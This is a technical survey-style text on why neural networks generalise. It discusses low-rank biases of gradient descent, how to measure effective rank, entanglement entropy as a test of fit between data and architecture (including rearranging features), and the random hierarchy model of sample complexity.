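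The *volume hypothesis* holds that most weights that fit the training data also generalise, so one could do without gradient descent and draw random weights until some fit. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies this procedure for matrix factorisation and proves that it generalises worse as the network gets wider but better as it gets deeper. This supports the view that gradient descent itself helps wide networks generalise, while the architecture of deep networks may favour good solutions without it.

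Other recent results confirm the low-rank tendency in restricted settings. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) finds that small random weights lead to low tubal rank, a different notion of tensor rank. For matrices, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of one-at-a-time learning require very restrictive initial weights, and examines how small the weights must be and when training must stop. The survey *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) collects reports of low rank in weight matrices, features and Jacobians (matrices of derivatives). These ranks all differ from the rank across a partition of the input, so a network with low-rank weights can still relate two image regions strongly, or the reverse.

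### From low rank to generalisation

A preference for low rank helps on new data only if a low-rank function describes those data. In the earlier four-bit example, a limit on rank excluded wrong functions for the first target but excluded the right function for the second, "$x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$". Training from small weights can fail on the second target even in a circuit wide enough to represent it, because all 12 training labels are 0 and a circuit whose outputs start near 0 fits them almost at once.

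Data can also have a low rank by one measure and a high rank by another. Yarotsky and colleagues apply their theorem to addition modulo $p$, written as a table with 1 where $x+y=z$ and 0 elsewhere. For $p=97$, the table has CP rank 97 over the complex numbers, while almost all tables of the same size have a CP rank of about 3,159. But separating any one of the three variables from the other two gives a matrix of rank 97, the maximum. A preference for low CP rank could therefore help to fill in missing entries, but a preference for low rank across these partitions would hinder this. In the theorem, a circuit with complex weights learns 97 equally large terms one after another, and each lowers the loss by $1/97$ of the initial loss. The circuit trains on every pair of numbers, so the theorem does not cover generalisation.

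Theorems describe how rank grows in circuits, and experiments on small tables show that it stays low when the target has low rank. The image experiments suggest that low-rank functions suit some real data. None of this work compares the rank of networks that generalise well with the rank of networks that do not. If low rank explains why some networks generalise better, a network trained on true labels should have a lower rank than the same architecture trained on random labels.

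### Estimating the effective rank of a trained network

One can compute a circuit's singular values across any block of the pooling tree without building the matrix. The matrix is a product $AB^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ and $B$ have one column for each channel that connects the block to the rest. The squares of its non-zero singular values are the non-zero eigenvalues of $(A^{\mathsf T}A)(B^{\mathsf T}B)$. With 100 channels, $A^{\mathsf T}A$ and $B^{\mathsf T}B$ are 100-by-100 matrices. One can compute them layer by layer, because pooling multiplies the merged blocks' matrices of inner products entry by entry. The representation functions should be orthonormal, as for the distance $D$.

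For other networks, one can sample a table of outputs:

1. Choose a partition $(I,J)$ and draw $K$ images, for example 500.
2. For every pair of images, combine the pixels in $I$ from one with the pixels in $J$ from the other. Record the network's score for a single class, before any conversion to probabilities. For $K=500$ this takes 250,000 evaluations.
3. Arrange the scores as a $K$-by-$K$ matrix, with one row for each choice of $I$ and one column for each choice of $J$. Subtract each row's mean, then each column's mean.
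4. Compute the singular values and count those above a threshold, such as 1% of the largest. This count is the effective rank.
5. Repeat with larger $K$, other thresholds and other partitions, and with the same architecture before training and after training on random labels.

The means are subtracted because a large constant in the score can push all but one of the singular values below the threshold. For example, if the score is the 4-by-4 identity matrix with 100 added to every entry, the singular values are 401, 1, 1 and 1, and a 1% threshold gives an effective rank of 1. Subtracting the means leaves three equal singular values, so the effective rank becomes 3. Subtraction also removes any function of $I$ alone or $J$ alone, so the result measures the interaction between $I$ and $J$ and no longer estimates separation rank.

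The effective rank can depend heavily on the threshold. For example, the earlier circuit with 32 equality tests, each of which returns only 0.1 when both bits are 0, has an exact rank of about 4.3 billion across the interleaved partition when the means are not subtracted. Its effective rank is 33 at a threshold of 5%, 529 at 0.5% and 5,489 at 0.05%. Plotting all the singular values, or reporting how many are needed for a stated relative error, is therefore better than giving a single count.

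The count also cannot exceed $K$, so it means little if it keeps rising as $K$ grows. A more serious problem is that nearly all of the combined images are unnatural, such as the left half of a 3 joined to the right half of a 7. Only the diagonal entries of the matrix come from real images, with both parts taken from the same picture. Two networks can agree on every real image and still have very different effective ranks, so a difference in rank is evidence about generalisation only if it accompanies a difference in test accuracy over several training runs.

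## Testing whether the data suit the network

To claim that an architecture suits a dataset, one must also measure the dataset, because the data determine whether a task needs the relations that the network can represent. Levine and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had no general way to do this. One candidate they mention is mutual information, which earlier work had found to decay as a power law in English Wikipedia, the works of Bach and the human genome. But mutual information is measured here without labels, so it cannot show which correlations matter for a task.

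In 2023 Alexander and colleagues proposed a measurement that does use the labels. They turn the dataset into a tensor and measure how closely a network's tensor can match it.

### Turning a dataset into a tensor

The task has two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$. Each example has $N$ features, such as single audio samples, and each feature is a short vector of length at most 1. A bit, for example, can become the pair $(b,1-b)$. The *data tensor* of $M$ examples is

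$$\mathcal D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}y_m\;x^{(1)}_m\otimes\cdots\otimes x^{(N)}_m.$$

When the inputs are bits, each example adds its label to a single entry. Each entry is therefore the share of examples with the corresponding input and label $+1$, minus the share with that input and label $-1$. Averaging over the whole distribution instead of a sample gives the *population* data tensor.

The network is a deep circuit that pools in pairs, with $R$ channels in every layer and separate weights at every position. Different channels may multiply one another. Its score is the inner product of its coefficient tensor $W$ and the example's outer product. Alexander and colleagues limit the norm of $W$ to at most 1, which keeps every score $h$ between $-1$ and 1. The hinge loss $\max\{0,1-yh\}$ is then simply $1-yh$, and its average is $1-\langle\mathcal D,W\rangle$. To minimise the loss, $W$ should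 point as nearly as possible in the direction of $\mathcal D$. The smallest distance the architecture allows is

$$\Delta=\min_W\left\|\frac{W}{\|W\|}-\frac{\mathcal D}{\|\mathcal D\|}\right\|,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the population tensor. It lies between 0 and $\sqrt2$.

### The necessary half and the sufficient half

The test uses the canonical partitions, which follow the pooling tree. Across each of them the network's tensor has rank at most $R$, so its entanglement entropy $S$ is at most $\ln R$. A data tensor close to it cannot have a much higher entropy. For $\varepsilon\le1/4$, Alexander and colleagues prove that $\Delta>\varepsilon$ if some canonical partition has

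$$S>\ln R+2\varepsilon\ln K+2\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix. Low entropy is therefore necessary for a good fit. It is also sufficient if it is low enough, since $\Delta\le\varepsilon$ whenever every canonical partition has

$$S\le\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8N-12}\ln R.$$

The proof of this half shows that low entropy forces the singular values to fall off quickly, so one can discard the small ones at every level of the tree.

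The two thresholds are very far apart. With 4,096 features of two numbers each, $R=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the necessary condition is an entropy across the halves of at most about 292, and the sufficient condition is an entropy of at most 0.000002. A random tensor would have an expected entropy above 1,400, so the necessary condition excludes most tensors. But the theorem is inconclusive for entropies between 0.000002 and 292, so the paper's "if and only if" is not exact. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a tensor can have almost no entropy and still have nearly full rank. If the singular values after the $R$-th are also known to be small, an entropy near $\ln R$ is sufficient.

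A network can classify perfectly with a large $\Delta$, although the paper describes a small $\Delta$ as accurate prediction. Low entanglement is necessary for a low loss under the norm limit, but not for a low error rate. For example, suppose the task is to tell whether the first 32 of 64 bits equal the last 32, with half of the examples in each class and all inputs within a class equally likely. Across the halves, $\mathcal D$ has $2^{32}-1$ equal singular values, so for a network with three channels $\Delta$ is almost $\sqrt2$, the worst possible value. But if the two halves are read as binary numbers $a$ and $b$, the score $\tfrac12-(a-b)^2$ is positive exactly when they are equal, and its rank is at most 3 across every canonical partition. Three channels are therefore enough to classify every input correctly.

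These conditions concern the population tensor, which nobody can observe. A separate result covers finite samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one can test slightly stricter versions of both conditions on the training data if

$$M\ge\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{\|\mathcal D_{\text{pop}}\|^2\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The sample is used only to estimate what the architecture could achieve on the population, so the result does not bound the trained network's test error. The norm in the denominator can also be tiny. If 64 independent fair bits determine the label, the squared norm is $2^{-64}$, and the required sample size is about $5\times10^{22}$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

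### Four bits in two orders

Let the label be $+1$ if $x_1=x_3$ and $x_2=x_4$, and $-1$ otherwise, again with half of the examples in each class. Each of the 4 matching inputs then has probability $1/8$, and each of the other 12 has probability $1/24$. Exchanging features 2 and 3 puts the partners next to each other. In units of $1/24$, the halves matrices before and after the exchange are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1&-1\\-1&3&-1&-1\\-1&-1&3&-1\\-1&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1&3\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-1&-1\\3&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

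The first has singular values 4, 4, 4 and 0, so its entropy is $\ln3=1.099$. The second has singular values 6.47, 2.47, 0 and 0, so its entropy is 0.381. The other canonical partitions separate single features, so the order does not affect them.

A network with two channels per layer fits the rearranged data exactly. With the data in their original order, its $\Delta$ is 0.61 and no choice of weights gives the right sign on all 16 inputs, so here the rearrangement improves the decisions as well as the fit.

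### Measuring a dataset and rearranging it

The data tensor is too large to store, but its entropy depends only on inner products between examples. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a batch of $M$ labelled examples and choose a canonical partition.
2. For every pair of examples $i$ and $j$, multiply the inner products of their features inside the block, and multiply the result by $y_iy_j$. Put these numbers in an $M$-by-$M$ matrix $G$. Do the same for the features outside the block, without the labels, to get $H$.
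3. Divide the eigenvalues of $GH$ by their sum. These are the shares $\rho_k$ from which one computes the entropy. Repeat for the other partitions.
4. To rearrange the features, compute the absolute correlation between every two of them. Split the features into two equal groups so that the correlations between the groups add up to as little as possible.
5. Split each group again in the same way until every group has one feature. The resulting tree gives the new order.
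6. Apply this order to the training, validation and test data, and train the network again.

Steps 4 and 5 use correlations because searching for the split with the lowest entropy would take far too long. Using correlations turns the search into a *minimum balanced cut* problem, which is still NP-hard but has good approximate solvers. On shuffled versions of an audio dataset, Alexander and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the correlation-based substitute and the entropy.

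They have no proof that the correlation-based substitute agrees with the entropy in general, and the substitute ignores the labels. In the four-bit example, partners have a correlation of $1/3$ and all other pairs have none, so the procedure finds the better order. But if all 16 inputs are equally likely, every correlation is zero and the procedure cannot distinguish the two orders, even though placing partners together still lowers the entropy from 1.386 to 0.693.

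### Results on audio, images and tables

Alexander and colleagues first tested whether accuracy falls as entanglement rises. They used Speech Commands, a set of recorded words. The task was to tell "yes" from other words, with 5,610 training recordings of 4,096 samples each. They swapped the positions of randomly chosen samples, up to 4,000 times, and trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network called S4 and a model with local self-attention. As the number of swaps grew, the average entropy rose and the test accuracy of all three models fell substantially. Three convolutional networks showed the same pattern on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, where the task was to recognise aeroplanes.

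This supports the predicted trend but does not test the thresholds. The entropies come from batches of 500 examples, and a tensor built from 500 examples has rank at most 500, so its entropy cannot exceed 6.2. A network of the analysed kind with 500 channels could match such a tensor exactly, whatever the order of its inputs. Shuffling also disrupts more than entanglement, because the same pattern no longer recurs at different positions, where a filter with shared weights could detect it.

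The next experiment was an attempt to recover the lost accuracy, starting from a random order. It used all the word classes, 2,048 samples per recording and a fifth of the recordings. The baseline was IGTD, an earlier method for arranging table columns as an image. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with the original order for comparison.

| Network | Random order | IGTD | Rearranged | Original order |
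|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 5.5 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 59.8 |
| S4 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 30.1 | 69.6 |
| Local self-attention | 7.8 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 48.1 |

Rearranging clearly helped, but it recovered only between an eighth and a third of the loss. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the rest of the loss involves properties outside their theory, such as the benefit of translation invariance. The gain was small on shuffled CIFAR-10 images, from 35.1% to 38.2%, but much larger on recordings stretched to 50,000 samples, where S4 rose from 18.2% to 82.2% and a convolutional network from 15.0% to 65.6%. Stretching makes neighbouring samples almost equal, which probably makes neighbours easier to find.

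The method suits tables because their columns have no meaningful order. On three standard tables, the new order raised the average accuracy of all three networks. The largest gain was for local self-attention on the "semeion" data, from 60.9% to 78.0%. IGTD did slightly better than the method in one of the nine cases. XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, was still more accurate than every network trained on the rearranged data. It scored 96%, 91% and 95.2% on the three tables, while the best network on each scored 91.2%, 89.7% and 93.4%.

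These gains are good evidence that feature order matters to local networks. They are weaker evidence for entanglement in particular, since any theory that favours locality implies that correlated features should be placed together.

Alexander and colleagues left text to future work. *L²M* (2025) has since made a related measurement, using language models to estimate the mutual information between adjacent blocks of text. The mutual information grows as a power of the block length, and the paper uses this growth to derive a condition on how well a language model can handle long contexts. As in the studies Levine and colleagues mention, the measurement does not use labels.

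### Counting training examples instead

A good match between data and architecture does not determine how many examples a network needs to generalise. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied that number without using rank. They introduced the *random hierarchy model*, which generates artificial examples from labels.

Each of $n_c$ classes can turn into any of $m$ groups of $s$ symbols. Each of those symbols can turn into any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels, so an example has $d=s^L$ features. In an image, the levels might be a face, its eyes and nose, and the edges that form them. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. The rules are random but fixed within a task, and no group can come from two different symbols. Groups from the same symbol are *synonyms*, because swapping one for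 another never changes the class.

In their experiments, networks deeper than $L$ learned the task from about

$$P^*\simeq n_c\,m^L$$

examples, where $P^*$ is the training set size at which the test error falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. With $L=3$, $s=2$ and $n_c=m=v=8$, that is 4,096 of the 16.8 million possible examples. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible examples, a number that grows exponentially with $d$. The experiment that shows this has only four features, though, and there the two formulas give $v^3$ and $v^4$, so the exponential gap is an extrapolation.

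All these networks were large enough to fit their training data perfectly, so the differences in test error are differences in generalisation. The experiments with pooling windows did not isolate this effect.

The explanation is that synonyms have the same statistical relation to the class, so a network can recognise them by how often they occur with each label. A class can produce the patch at a given position through $m^L$ sequences of choices, spread over $mv$ possible groups. Each group gets about $m^{L-1}/v$ of these sequences, with random differences between classes of relative size

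$$\left(\frac{m^{L-1}}{v}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

These differences are the signal. Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)$ have a given class and a given group at that position, so the sampling noise has relative size

$$\left(\frac{P}{n_cmv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The signal exceeds the noise once $P$ is larger than $n_cm^L$.

Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by choosing rules that make every group equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the tree then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible examples. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples in the "lazy" training regime, in which their internal features barely change. The architecture could represent the solution in both cases, so a lower maximum rank can't explain either failure.

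For CIFAR-10, they estimate $P^*$ at between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. The estimate assumes $L=3$ and $m$ between 5 and 15, values they consider reasonable but did not measure. With $L=4$ and $m=15$, the formula would give about 500,000.

### Extensions of the hierarchy model

The 2023 paper proved its mechanism only for a simplified network and a single training step. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that an $L$-layer convolutional network can learn the model from $O(m^{(1+o(1))L})$ examples, close to the original estimate. They train one layer at a time and assume the group size $s$ is known, so the network's windows match the tree. They do not prove that shallow networks need more examples.

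*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes the fixed tree. Its rules produce groups of two or three symbols, so the learner also has to find where each group begins, and the same string can be parsed in several ways. The number of examples needed still follows a power law in the number of rules and the vocabulary size, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers agree with the prediction.

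*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies prediction of the last symbol in a sequence. In this task, convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do, because locality and weight sharing match the way the data are generated. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies features that occur with very unequal frequency and derives the learning curve from the number of rules a network can infer from its training set.

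### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The hierarchy model produces data with low entanglement. Suppose there are two classes and the symbols are in groups of two. Once the hidden symbol above a block is known, the block's contents give no further information about the label or the other features. Across the canonical partition that separates the block from the other features, the population tensor is therefore a sum of at most $v$ products, one for each possible hidden symbol. Its entropy is at most $\ln v$, and a circuit with $v$ channels and a matching pooling tree can fit it exactly. Both accounts are reasons to use architectures that follow the tree in the data.

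However, the bound $\ln v$ does not depend on $m$, while the number of training examples grows as $m^L$. The bound also holds for the version without correlations between groups and labels, which deep networks failed to learn. The simplest case of that version is parity, the earlier rank-1 example that gradient descent struggles to learn. Its data tensor has zero entropy in any order when the bits are independent and fair. Low entanglement is a condition for representing the solution, and correlations between patches and labels help training find it.

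The order of the features also plays a different role in the two accounts. Deep fully connected networks learned the hierarchy model with a similar scaling, although the order of the features makes no systematic difference to them. One could therefore test both accounts on data from the model by shuffling the features and changing $m$ separately. Shuffling should harm convolutional networks but not fully connected ones, while a larger $m$ should increase the number of examples that both kinds of network need.
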